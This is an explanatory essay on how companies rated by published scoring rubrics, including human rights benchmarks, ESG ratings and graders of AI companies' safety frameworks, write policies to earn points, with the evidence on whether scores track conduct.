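# How Rated Organizations Write Policies to Fit Published Scoring Rubrics

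## What a published scoring rubric is and how a company can score well on one

Many outside bodies, called raters, score companies on how they treat workers, customers, the environment or the public. A rater normally publishes its criteria and scoring levels in a document called a rubric. Each scored item in a rubric, such as "has a human rights policy", is an indicator. The rater's researchers check each indicator against what the company has published and add up the points. A rating based mostly on evidence from the company itself is a disclosure-based rating. People who consult the score mostly want to know about practice, meaning what the company does rather than what its documents say. But the company can read the rubric too, and it writes most of the documents the researchers use to grade it.

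ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, chiefly for investors. S&P Global's *How to Communicate Your CSA Results* distinguishes companies that take part in the firm's assessment from those the firm scores on public information. Human rights benchmarks rank companies on their respect for the rights of workers and of people living near their operations. The Business and Human Rights Centre, in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (2026), counted three published so far that year, including one of its own. Privacy rankings cover how internet and telephone companies handle personal data, and often speech as well. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Indicators* lists 58 items, on which the organization ranked 26 companies.

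More recently, raters have begun to score AI companies, and in particular their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies for the research group SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades them alongside other evidence.

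### How a rubric turns documents into points

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark is a good example because its rater, the World Benchmarking Alliance, explains the scoring in unusual detail. The Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) covers 105 companies in food, clothing, extractives, electronics and car manufacturing. It divides 100 points among seven areas. Policy commitments and board-level accountability are worth 5 points each. Management systems are worth 15, and so is due diligence, the work of finding and dealing with human rights risks. Remedies for people harmed, specific practices on matters such as wages and child labor, and responses to serious allegations are worth 20 each.

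Every indicator within an area has the same weight. Each indicator has two to six elements, and a researcher marks each element 0 or 1. The two elements of the first indicator under policy commitments are a public policy statement committing the company to respect human rights and one committing it to either of two international standards. If all nine indicators in that area apply to a company, each of those statements earns it about 0.28 points (5 divided by 9, then by 2). If some indicators do not apply to the company's industry, the others count for slightly more.

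The Alliance also tells companies which wording will pass. "Commits to respect", "adheres to" and "upholds" normally count as a clear commitment, while "strives to ensure X is respected" and "recognises the principles of X" do not. A policy that says the company "complies with" a standard gets the point, but one that describes its commitments as "consistent with" the same standard does not. Raters should not reward vague language, and a common list helps them mark consistently, but it also means that a company can raise a score from 0 to 1 by changing one verb.

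Policy commitments earn only five points in this benchmark, but a company's words may matter more than that suggests because of where the rest of the evidence comes from.

The first six areas account for 80 of the 100 points, and researchers score them using only the company's own website, reports and other public documents. They use press articles and outside reports only for serious allegations, and even then they judge the company's response from company sources.

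### One rating cycle

The Alliance published these criteria in October 2024 and the results in early 2026, so companies had more than a year to read the criteria before they received their results. Raters often seek input before they finalize their criteria. Ranking Digital Rights' *2019 Research Process* describes how the organization invited public comment on its draft revisions and incorporated the comments into the final version.

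Researchers then collect documents, usually within set dates. For its climate benchmark, the World Benchmarking Alliance ignored anything that was not public by 31 August 2025. For its human rights benchmark, the Alliance requires most evidence to be less than three years old but exempts policies. A company therefore has to keep updating the evidence of its practices but can keep scoring for an old policy that is still in force.

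In Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*, one researcher evaluates each element, a second checks the evaluation, and the core team settles their differences before any company sees the draft score.

Next the rater asks the company for comments. The World Benchmarking Alliance puts each draft on an online portal. According to its *Company engagement process*, a company that only opens the portal is listed as "engaged" on its scorecard, even if it sends no feedback. A company that does not engage loses the right to appeal. The comment stage for the 2026 round ran from July to November 2025. Its purpose, according to the Alliance's *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results*, was to find overlooked information and let companies "clarify or supplement their disclosures". This protects companies from researchers' mistakes, but it also shows a company which elements it has missed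 before the score is final. A few months is long enough to publish a new page but rarely long enough to reorganize a supply chain. A cut-off date like the one in the climate benchmark limits how far a company can exploit this.

After publication, companies had until 13 February 2026 to appeal if they believed the Alliance had missed public information or miscalculated their score. Climate Action 100+, an investor group, plans to include the Alliance's assessments in its own benchmark in October 2026, according to its *Company Review and Redress Process*.

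The rater then revises the criteria and the cycle starts again, every two years in the Alliance's case. Some revisions add items. The Global Child Forum's *Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) announces that an indicator on consulting children, which the Forum had tried out in two earlier rounds, now counts toward the final score. Other revisions change how points are awarded. Until 2024, a company had to meet all of an indicator's basic requirements before the Alliance would give it points for the more advanced ones. Stakeholders complained that this system was complex and hard to reproduce, and the Alliance now scores each element independently. The new system is easier to check, but it also lets a company earn points for whichever elements are easiest to meet.

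### Four ways to raise a score

Four hypothetical clothing companies all earn the point for the rubric's element on working hours. To earn it, a company needs a public policy statement that either commits it to the working-hours convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, or rules out requiring employees to work more than 48 hours a week, or 60 with overtime.

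| Way to raise the score | What the company does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed practice | Cuts factory weeks from 66 hours to 58 and publishes the 60-hour rule | Improves conduct and informs the public |
| New disclosure | Publishes the 60-hour rule, which its factories have kept for years | Informs the public; conduct stays the same |
| New promise | Publishes the 60-hour rule while its factories still run 66-hour weeks | Neither, unless practice follows |
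| Rewording | Replaces "strives to respect" the ILO convention with "commits to respect" it; factories still run 66-hour weeks | Neither, unless practice follows |

Ranking Digital Rights gives the same zero for "no disclosure found" as for a plain "no", so a company with a good but unreported practice scores like a company without one. When it reports the practice, its score rises even though the practice hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same effect in their own scores, where an AI company with strong internal practices and thin documents may score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. New disclosure still deserves more credit than it usually gets, because it gives users, unions and journalists a public statement to test the company against.

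Ranking Digital Rights wants companies to assess how their business affects users' rights, but its research guidance does not require them to publish the detailed results, because these may be sensitive. A company need only disclose that it does them and what the process covers, so the public learns little about what the assessments found.

A new promise is harder to judge. On the day the third company publishes its rule, its workers' hours stay the same, and a reader who takes the rule as a description of the factories is worse informed than before. The World Benchmarking Alliance argues that a policy commitment sets the tone at the top and should trigger the internal actions needed to meet it. That may well happen, since a union could quote the rule to a factory manager, or a buyer could write it into a contract. If the hours then fall, the company has changed its practice, and workers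 benefit from the date of that change. If they never fall, the statement was rubric-shaped wording, which is text that a company writes or rewrites to match an indicator without a matching change in practice.

Rewording can have the least substance of the four, as in the table, but it sometimes makes a promise stricter, so the reader has to check the new text.

A company's motive is a poor guide to whether its practices have improved. The Alliance offers its methodology as a road map and hopes companies will follow it, so a company that writes its policy to fit the rubric is doing what the rater invited it to do. Workers get shorter shifts even if the company made the change only to raise its ranking. But a researcher who has only the published policy cannot tell the four companies apart. The benchmark's separate indicators on working hours, which are among its specific practices, help, although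 the researcher relies on company documents for those too.

### What makes a promise binding

A promise can constrain a company before it comes due, and some promises do so far more than others. Bindingness is how much a text limits what its author may later do. A reader can judge it by asking who must act, what they must do and by when, what exceptions the text allows, who decides whether an exception applies, and who outside the company can check.

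Two clauses from AI companies' safety frameworks lie far apart on this scale. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures to manage the safety of its models. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". Both clauses appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models.

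xAI could do nothing at all and still be true to its sentence. Meta's sentence has an actor, an action and a trigger, and a reader could in principle catch the company breaking it. It is weaker on the remaining parts. Meta does not say in the clause who assesses whether a model has reached the threshold, or who decides that the risk is beyond mitigation, and a company that believes in its own safeguards will seldom reach that conclusion. Nor does the clause give any outsider a way to check.

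An escape clause is wording that lets the author set a commitment aside. Some are easy to spot, such as "where appropriate" or "unless competitors proceed". Others come from what the author leaves unspecified, such as who judges that a risk can't be mitigated.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promise

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and the first appeared that September. They became a general expectation on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish one. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty had published a policy and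 six had not. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies now also have legal duties concerning such policies in California and the European Union.

The policies have fairly similar contents. A company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with building biological weapons, and sets thresholds for them. It describes how and when it will test for those capabilities, how it will protect the model from theft, and what safeguards it will add before release. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve provided for some form of oversight and for updating the policy.

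Much of this concerns models that the company had not yet built when it wrote the text. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the frameworks as setting out measures that developers "intend to implement" as their models become more capable. A clothing company can publish its working hours, but an AI company has no practice to report for a threshold that none of its models has reached. A rater who scores that clause is scoring a promise and can examine little besides how binding it is.

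The strongest commitment in the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Each company sets those thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies risk assessment before and during training and the use of evaluation results (commitment I), the role of home governments in setting thresholds (II), and the sharing of unpublished details with governments and other trusted actors (VII). Companies also promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text does not name anyone other than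 the company to decide when that exception applies.

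## Three views of what a published rubric does to the organizations it scores

A rater who grades a text like the Seoul commitments hopes that companies will respond by becoming safer. Researchers disagree about whether they will. Skeptics think companies mainly find out which sentences earn points and add them to their policies. Supporters think a public score raises standards, because companies dislike ranking below their competitors and because people can hold them to a published promise. A third group thinks either can happen, depending on what the rater scores and how it checks. Much of the theory comes from studies of schools, hospitals and employee pay, and little of it was written with corporate rubrics in mind.

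### Rubrics buy wording

Meyer and Rowan (1977) made the oldest version of the skeptics' case in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They wanted to explain why organizations kept adding departments, official goals and written policies when researchers kept finding that everyday work did not follow them. They concluded, without assuming that anyone was cheating, that organizations adopt many of these things because the public, the professions and the law expect them to. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work.

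The expected policies are hard to follow in practice because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. Managers who enforced every rule and measured the results would mostly publicize their own failures, so they keep the policies and let staff sort out the work informally. Sociologists call the lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling. Goals become vague, and organizations count procedures instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals report on treatment rather than cures, and schools on students rather than learning.

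They didn't expect decoupling everywhere. Customers and governments can inspect a car and take legal action over a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Decoupling is most likely where outsiders struggle to judge the product, which is true of most of what corporate rubrics try to score. A shopper can't see the hours people worked to make a shirt. It is even harder to see whether an AI company has prevented a catastrophe, since the main evidence is that nothing happened.

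Inspection tends to uncover things that damage confidence, so organizations try to minimize it. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the outsiders who deal with these organizations often prefer not to look closely either. A skeptic would say that a disclosure-based rating suits both sides, because the company supplies documents and the rater can score them without visiting a factory.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added a different kind of gap, which they thought was becoming more common. The organization carries out its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. For example, an AI company could test every model on schedule against a threshold set too high to matter. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores would miss this, because they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good.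 An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own rules would also miss it.

Rankings can also change what people inside an organization think good work is. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them. Many deans disliked the ranking but could not ignore it, because applicants, employers and university presidents all used it. Schools shifted scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores, and some moved weaker applicants into part-time programs that the ranking did not count. Part of this was gaming, but the schools also changed in substance to match what the ranking measured. This goes beyond rewording policies, and for a skeptic it may be worse, because staff come to share the rater's idea of quality, including its blind spots.

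Economists reach a similar conclusion by studying incentives. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides time among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has less reason to spend time on anything the test leaves out, and the employer may do better by paying a flat wage. If the same holds for companies, a rubric that measures policies better than practice could make practice worse, because staff who used to visit suppliers might draft reports instead.

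### How a company would spend ten units of effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can encourage the kind of effort the scorer wants. In their model, the scorer sees only the results of effort, such as a test mark. Whoever is being scored divides a fixed amount of effort in whatever way earns the highest score. Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet.

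Suppose instead that a clothing company has ten units of effort and its factories run 66-hour weeks. The numbers here are invented, though the pattern matches the classroom one. The company can put effort into wording (rewriting its policy to fit the rubric), selective reporting (publishing figures from its best factories), or cutting hours.

At first the rater scores only the policy. A unit of effort earns 3 points if spent on wording and 2 if spent on cutting hours. Cutting hours earns points because a company that shortens its weeks also ends up with a stricter written rule, but more slowly. Ten units earn 30 points if spent on wording and 20 if spent on cutting hours, so a company that cares only about its score won't cut hours. The rater can't fix this by making the policy item worth more, because doubling its value raises the totals to 60 and 40.

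Now the rater adds a second item, for published records of hours worked. Selective reporting earns 3 points a unit on this item, and cutting hours again earns 2. Wording and selective reporting each raise only one item. Cutting hours is slower on each item but raises both, so it earns 4 points a unit in total and becomes the company's best choice.

| Rubric | Ten units on wording | Ten units on selective reporting | Ten units on cutting hours |
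|---|---|---|---|
| Policy item only | **30** | 0 | 20 |
| Policy and records items, equal weight | 30 | 30 | **40** |
| Same two items, policy counts triple | **90** | 30 | 80 |
| Equal weight, but cutting hours is twice as hard | **30** | **30** | 20 |

If the rater triples the weight of the policy item, focusing on wording is again the best choice. With these numbers, cutting hours is best as long as neither item counts more than twice as much as the other.

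In the last row, cutting hours is twice as hard, so each unit spent on it earns only 1 point on each item, and no choice of weights makes it the company's best option. Ten units spent on shorter hours would earn 10 points on each item. The company can earn the same points with 3⅓ units of wording and 3⅓ units of selective reporting, then use the remaining 3⅓ units to raise its score further.

In cases like this one, you can test whether any set of weights will lead the company to put all its effort into real change. For each item, you divide what a unit of real change earns by what a unit of cosmetic effort earns, then add the fractions. If the total is at least 1, some set of weights will have that effect, and if it is below 1, none will. The total was 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, when cutting hours earned 2 points on each item, and 2/3 when it earned 1 point.

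Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version for any number of items and kinds of effort. Their test is whether less than one unit of some other mix of effort would do at least as well on every item as one unit of the effort the scorer wants. If so, no scoring rule that rewards better results can get anyone to make the wanted effort. If not, a weighted sum of the item scores can, and a more complicated formula achieves nothing that the weighted sum cannot. The result doesn't depend on how much total effort is available, so it is the same for companies with many resources and companies with few.

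The model assumes that a company cares only about its score, but a real one may cut hours because a union insists or because tired workers make mistakes. It also assumes that the scorer knows exactly how much each kind of effort earns, which no human rights or AI rater does, and that the company always wants more points. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), by contrast, the people being scored want only to pass and may not fully understand the rule. Some rated companies surely want only a respectable grade and are unsure what earns it. Such a company has no reason to keep improving once it is fairly confident of getting that grade.

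### Rubrics raise standards

Supporters judge a published rubric against having no rubric at all. A company that treats workers badly seldom suffers for it if customers and investors can't compare it with its competitors. The organization behind the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has called this a "market failure", according to *Ranking for human rights?*, a case study of the benchmark. The organization's remedy is a free public ranking that encourages companies to "race to the top".

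The scoresheets show how such a race might work. In 2019 Adidas scored 83.3 out of 100 and the oil company Petrobras scored 46.6. Petrobras met every requirement for paying a living wage in its own operations but none for security, which includes how a company assesses and works with local communities. A manager at Petrobras could see where to start improving, and an investor could ask why the company hadn't started. Both knew that Petrobras would be scored again. When the benchmark revised its method in 2021, it moved from scoring companies every year to every two years, to give them more time to make changes and disclose more.

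Supporters also value disclosure for its own sake. To report hours for each factory, a company must first collect them, and its managers may learn something unwelcome in the process.

Companies sometimes complain that this approach is unfair to those that do good work without publicizing it. In 2017, a representative of the clothing company Next objected that the benchmark's method didn't fully account for what companies were doing in their supply chains. Stelling and colleagues have a good answer to the equivalent complaint about scoring AI companies. They chose criteria covering practices they think companies ought to document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues see that exposure as the accountability that safety frameworks exist to provide.

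*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, 2013) defends some of the promises about corporate social responsibility (CSR) that companies do not yet keep. It argues that talk can itself help to bring about change, even though most people call a gap between words and deeds hypocrisy. When a company announces an ideal it would like to meet, its employees and critics can press it to live up to that ideal. If critics punish every promise that runs ahead of practice, companies will learn to promise only what they already do.

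This works only if somebody notices the gap and cares about it, and a rater is well placed to do both. Even Meyer and Rowan saw a version of it. They thought that employees who join in an organization's displays of confidence also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that their good faith was in no way fraudulent.

The fullest early argument for grading AI companies' safety frameworks came from Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published one. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They expected the first frameworks to have serious shortcomings and thought grading could expose these in time for companies to fix them, much as peer review does in science. They also argued that regulators may someday be legally required to judge such documents and need to start learning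 how, that the public mostly lacks the expertise to judge them, and that grading might help the industry develop best practices.

Alaga and colleagues, too, hoped for a race to the top, since many AI companies want people to see them as responsible. They expected this incentive to be strongest if the grades were public and people saw the grading as legitimate. They also worried about "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is, and they saw outside grading as a defense against it. A skeptic would say that grading documents is more likely to encourage safety washing. Alaga and colleagues expected companies to respond to poor grades by improving their frameworks, but those improvements start in the document, and whether they go further depends on the company.

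Stelling and colleagues built on this list after scoring twelve frameworks for SaferAI. Their most persuasive addition is the argument that once one company has committed to hiring outside auditors, its competitors can't easily claim that this is impractical. The median company scored 18%, but a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues also explained each company's score on all 65 criteria and suggested improvements.

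SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks, that of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as the paper discloses in a footnote. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. A supporter would say that expert advice led to better commitments, which is the purpose of the exercise. A skeptic would say that G42 learned what the people who write the rubric like to read. The text of the framework fits both explanations, and only G42's conduct could show which is right.

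### It depends on what the rater scores and how it checks

The third group can use Kleinberg and Raghavan's result as readily as skeptics can, because it describes both rubrics that work and rubrics that fail. Besides the student, Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss a restaurant on a review site that ranks places by ratings and number of visitors. The owner can pay for flattering reviews, or pay people to check in, but better food raises both numbers at once. A rater could likewise combine items that a company can raise together only by changing its practice. Payroll records, interviews with workers and a written limit on hours would be hard to fake all at once.

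They also reject the opposite extreme, a score that companies cannot affect. Companies could not game such a score, but it would give them no reason to improve either.

People have argued about what the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark should score since before its first ranking. During the 2015 consultation, the Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity objected to proposed indicators that credited companies for joining initiatives with other companies and civil society groups, because membership was weak evidence of performance. The 2021 revision gave more weight to company practices. *Ranking for human rights?* calculates that commitments and procedures then made up 55% of the score and performance 45%. Under the same grouping, the split in the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2026 methodology is 60% to 40%.

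Two mining disasters exposed the weakness of those scores. In 2019 Rio Tinto was the benchmark's top mining company. In May 2020, with the state government's approval, it destroyed two sacred Aboriginal caves in Western Australia to expand a mine. Thirty-five Aboriginal and human rights groups asked the benchmark to strip the company of its ranking, which they called misleading to investors. The benchmark attached a statement about the destruction to Rio Tinto's result. A year earlier, after a dam owned by Brazil's Vale collapsed and killed 270 people, the benchmark had removed Vale's scores.

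A skeptic will see high scores beside terrible conduct. The third group will see a rubric that gave too much credit for procedures and had no good way to measure what was happening at particular sites. Two cases can't show which view is right, since some highly rated companies will cause disasters under almost any rubric, and lower-rated ones may cause more. The benchmark's disclaimer describes its results as a proxy for good human rights management and "not an absolute measure of performance".

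How the rater checks matters as much as what it scores. Alaga and colleagues include three criteria on whether a company will follow its framework: whether the staff who carry it out have enough time and money, whether the company rewards them for complying, and whether the product team can overrule them. The published framework will rarely settle these questions, and a company that wanted a good grade could simply assert the right answers. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveys of outside experts, workshops in which experts compare and revise their grades, or audits in which a third party sees confidential information and talks to key staff. To check whether a company has implemented its framework, they recommend regular audits, perhaps every year.

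The World Benchmarking Alliance lists the verbs that will earn a point, while Alaga and colleagues offer no sample commitments. They count this as a limitation because a company may not know what to do with its grade, but it also makes their rubric harder to copy from. Scoring is less consistent, however. They acknowledge that many of their criteria are difficult to measure objectively and require judgment that few people are qualified to make.

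A rater can also give more points for wording that binds the company. Stelling and colleagues, for example, score "we may consider" lower than "we will". A company can still make that change in an afternoon, but the new sentence may have consequences later. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In terms of the ten units of effort, a binding sentence uses more units than a vague one, so wording earns fewer points per unit and real change becomes relatively more attractive. This helps only if the scorer notices when a company adds "we will" at the start of a sentence and an escape clause at the end.

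The weakness of "it depends" is that someone who believes it can explain any result afterwards. To make the view useful, its supporters have to predict beforehand which rubrics will change practice and which will only change documents. They also rely on audits and interviews, which companies can refuse. If Meyer and Rowan are right, organizations whose standing depends on looking proper will resist such inspections most, and may turn the ones they do accept into a ritual. The checks could then be missing in the companies that need them most.

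### Four questions on which the views part

The three views differ on whether companies' conduct improves as their scores rise. Skeptics expect scores to rise without a change in practice. Supporters expect practice to follow, though perhaps years later, so a rise in scores with no immediate change in conduct fits both views. The third group expects scores to track conduct closely where the rater uses evidence that the company did not write, and loosely elsewhere. Testing these views requires a measure of conduct that was not used in the score, such as fines, accidents or violations found by inspectors. ESG ratings have the longest record to test.

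Two policies can contain the same approved phrases but leave the companies that wrote them with very different amounts of freedom. Supporters need scorers to notice the difference most of the time, or the competition they hope for will reward better drafting. Skeptics expect companies to keep learning what passes. Stelling and colleagues had several researchers review every score for consistency and published their reasoning, but they accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about ambiguous passages. Even if scorers agreed, they could all be accepting the same empty sentence. A better test would be to show scorers pairs of texts that match the rubric equally well but bind the company to different degrees.

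Publishing a promise is easy, so the defense of aspirational talk depends on what happens when keeping the promise would mean delaying a product or losing a supplier. If companies usually keep their word, or at least face consequences for breaking it, a rubric that draws out promises has been useful even if practice did not change at first. If they quietly rewrite the policy, the skeptics were right that the points rewarded only words. Some rewriting is legitimate, because a company may have learned that its original plan was a bad one, so a later version has to be read alongside any reasons the company gives for it.

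Supporters of scoring need the rubric to be public, because a company can't aim for a standard it hasn't seen, and nobody could check whether the rater had applied it fairly. Skeptics see a published rubric as an answer key. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a robust solution, because people can work out much of a rule by watching its results, and insiders will know more than outsiders. Raters can also publish most of the rubric and score a few held-out indicators without announcing them beforehand. If a company improves on the announced indicators but not on comparable held-out ones, it has probably been writing its policies to raise its score.

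## Whether ESG scores rise through better conduct or better paperwork

ESG raters revise their rubrics often, and researchers can use each revision to see how companies respond. Suppose a rater gives more weight to water-saving programs. If companies' scores on those programs rise over the next few years, the companies may have started saving water, but if the scores rise in the same month, the companies have probably done something quicker, such as rewriting their policies.

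Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia, finance professors at Pennsylvania State University, found in *ESG Ratings Management* (2024) that scores on average do rise in the same month. They used ten years of ratings from Sustainalytics, Morningstar's ESG rating firm. Sustainalytics gives a company a raw score from 0 to 100 on each indicator, multiplies it by the indicator's weight and adds up the results. It used 163 indicators over the decade but about 63 for the average company in any month, and the average indicator carried 1.6% of the rating. Because the raw scores and weights were separate, the researchers could tell a company that did better on an indicator from one whose rating rose only because a strong indicator now counted for more.

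The sample included only companies that Sustainalytics had rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019, so that companies joining or leaving couldn't distort the averages. It excluded banks, insurers and utilities. That left 300 companies and nearly 1.8 million raw scores, each for one company on one indicator in one month.

### How much scores rise

Sustainalytics raised the weight of an indicator for a particular company about 27,700 times in this sample. On average, the weight rose from 1.54% to 1.98% of the rating, and the raw score rose from 46.2 to 47.2 in the same month. Weights also fell about 23,700 times, but raw scores kept rising slowly, as Sustainalytics scores did throughout the decade.

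A plain average can mislead because, when the weight changed, a company might have been improving on everything, or every company might have been improving on board diversity. Cornaggia and Cornaggia therefore compared each raw score with the company's usual score on that indicator, its other scores that month, and other companies' scores on the same indicator that month. They then estimated how many points the raw score changed with each extra percentage point of weight.

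| Comparison | Points of raw score per percentage point of weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All indicators | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Environmental indicators | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Social indicators | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Governance indicators | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| All indicators, using the monthly change in weight | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| All indicators, change in score against increases in weight only | 0.33 | 0.19 |

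Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, before they rule out chance. The estimate for all indicators narrowly meets that threshold, and the estimate for social indicators meets it more comfortably. The environmental estimate is larger but less certain, and the governance effect could easily be zero. In the last comparison, almost all of the effect came from environmental indicators. The estimate was positive in ten of the eleven calendar years and statistically significant in five.

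These effects are small. Cornaggia and Cornaggia describe a gain of 0.90 points as about 14% of a typical change in raw score, but their "typical change" of 6.56 points is the standard deviation of monthly changes, and in most months a score doesn't change at all. The gain is about one point on a 100-point scale. Since Sustainalytics used only 17 different values, most often 0 or 100, an average gain of one point could mean that one company in a hundred went from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't change. One more point on an indicator with a weight of 1.98% adds 0.02 points to a company's overall rating. Raw scores were also rising by about 0.10 points a month on average, so a typical increase in weight raised them about as much as ten months of ordinary drift.

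The gain may not last either. The main regression includes the weight in the month before and the month after, with coefficients of -0.38 and -0.44. Neither is statistically significant, but adding them to 0.90 leaves 0.08. On these figures, an indicator whose weight rose by a percentage point some time ago and stayed up would score less than a tenth of a point higher. The sums are similar when the researchers include three or six months on either side. They are too imprecise to be strong evidence, but they don't fit well with any explanation in which the company made a permanent improvement. A company that had cleaned up a factory should have kept its higher score, and so should one that had merely drafted a policy.

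### Whether companies behaved any better

Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked for changes in practice in two sources that Sustainalytics did not write. The first was RepRisk, a company that collects news of harmful incidents such as spills and labor disputes. They split each raw score into the part that the indicator's weight could account for and the rest. The weight-driven part did not predict fewer incidents over the next twelve months. Every estimate was within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, even when severe, novel or widely reported incidents counted more heavily. Higher values of the rest of the score predicted slightly more incidents that cut across environmental, social and governance matters.

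The second source was the US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic chemicals, which records how many pounds each company releases, recycles, treats or transfers. Cornaggia and Cornaggia ran 42 regressions on these quantities, for the same year and up to two years later. The weight-driven part of the score was significant at the 10 percent level in three of them, and chance alone would produce about four such results. Two of the three were reductions, one in chemicals sent elsewhere for treatment and one in total transfers two years later, and the largest was about 0.005 standard deviations.

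They conclude that the improvements look cosmetic, but the tests are weaker than they appear. The weight-driven part of the score is in effect the weight itself on a different scale, so the regressions test whether incidents become rarer when weights rise. For any given company and month, they also match every environmental indicator, whether it concerns water or suppliers, with the same count of environmental incidents. A company's weights add up to 100%, and the environmental share stays fairly stable, so when one environmental indicator gains weight, another usually loses it. Because both are matched with the same number of incidents, the two changes largely cancel out.

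If a company cut its water use because the water indicator gained weight, these results might not show it. A one-point gain on one of sixty-odd indicators would also probably not prevent many oil spills. The tests suggest that large improvements in conduct are unlikely, but they provide little evidence about small ones.

Outside measures can also mislead. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite research by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies could look greener by selling polluting plants while pollution stayed the same. The seller would report lower toxic releases, and its score could rise, without any benefit to the people living near the plant.

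### Companies, analysts and the draft report

If companies didn't change their practices within a month, their scores changed for another reason. Cornaggia and Cornaggia think companies influenced their scores during the last step of the rating process, when Sustainalytics sends each company a draft report and asks for comments and further information. Simon MacMahon, then head of ESG research at Sustainalytics, said that new information does not always change a rating, "but we do listen", and that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view".

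Sustainalytics might double the weight of an indicator for a policy on money laundering. In the feedback step, a company would open its draft report and see a zero on that indicator, which now lowers its overall score twice as much. One of its lawyers could write a short policy, or find one that the company adopted years ago and never put on its website, and send it to the analyst. The analyst would raise the score before the report came out, and the researchers would later see the weight and the score go up in the same month. The published scores wouldn't show whether the policy was new.

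The best evidence for this account comes from comparing three types of indicator. Sustainalytics intends some indicators to measure preparedness (such as having a human rights policy), some disclosure (such as reporting on supply chain monitoring) and some performance (such as employee turnover). Raw scores responded most strongly to weight among the preparedness indicators, which made up about a third of the observations. A company can write a simple policy faster than it can reduce employee turnover.

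The researchers sorted the 163 indicators themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. They count programs to reduce greenhouse gas emissions as preparedness, although a serious program takes more than writing a document. They count membership of the UN Global Compact as performance, although members join by pledging to follow principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. The results are still consistent with companies raising their scores through quick paperwork, but they don't show that any particular company wrote a policy.

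Cornaggia and Cornaggia also expected companies to try harder when more of their investors and customers cared about ESG. The response was generally larger for companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders and for those that earned more of their revenue in Europe. They call the first pattern "not stark" and say Europe's stricter regulation could explain the second.

Sustainalytics does not appear to have favored companies by dropping indicators on which they did badly. Companies averaged 61.5 points on the indicators it was about to drop and 47.6 on new ones, the opposite of what favoritism would produce.

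The other possibility, that Sustainalytics might have changed how it scored an indicator when it changed the weight, is harder to dismiss. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that raw scores changed more when weights rose, as this explanation predicts. They rejected it mainly because a change in scoring could lower scores as easily as raise them. But an analyst who has just learned that an indicator matters more may search harder for evidence about it. In a disclosure-based rating, where a company often gets no credit for a practice the analyst hasn't found, searching harder will mostly raise scores.

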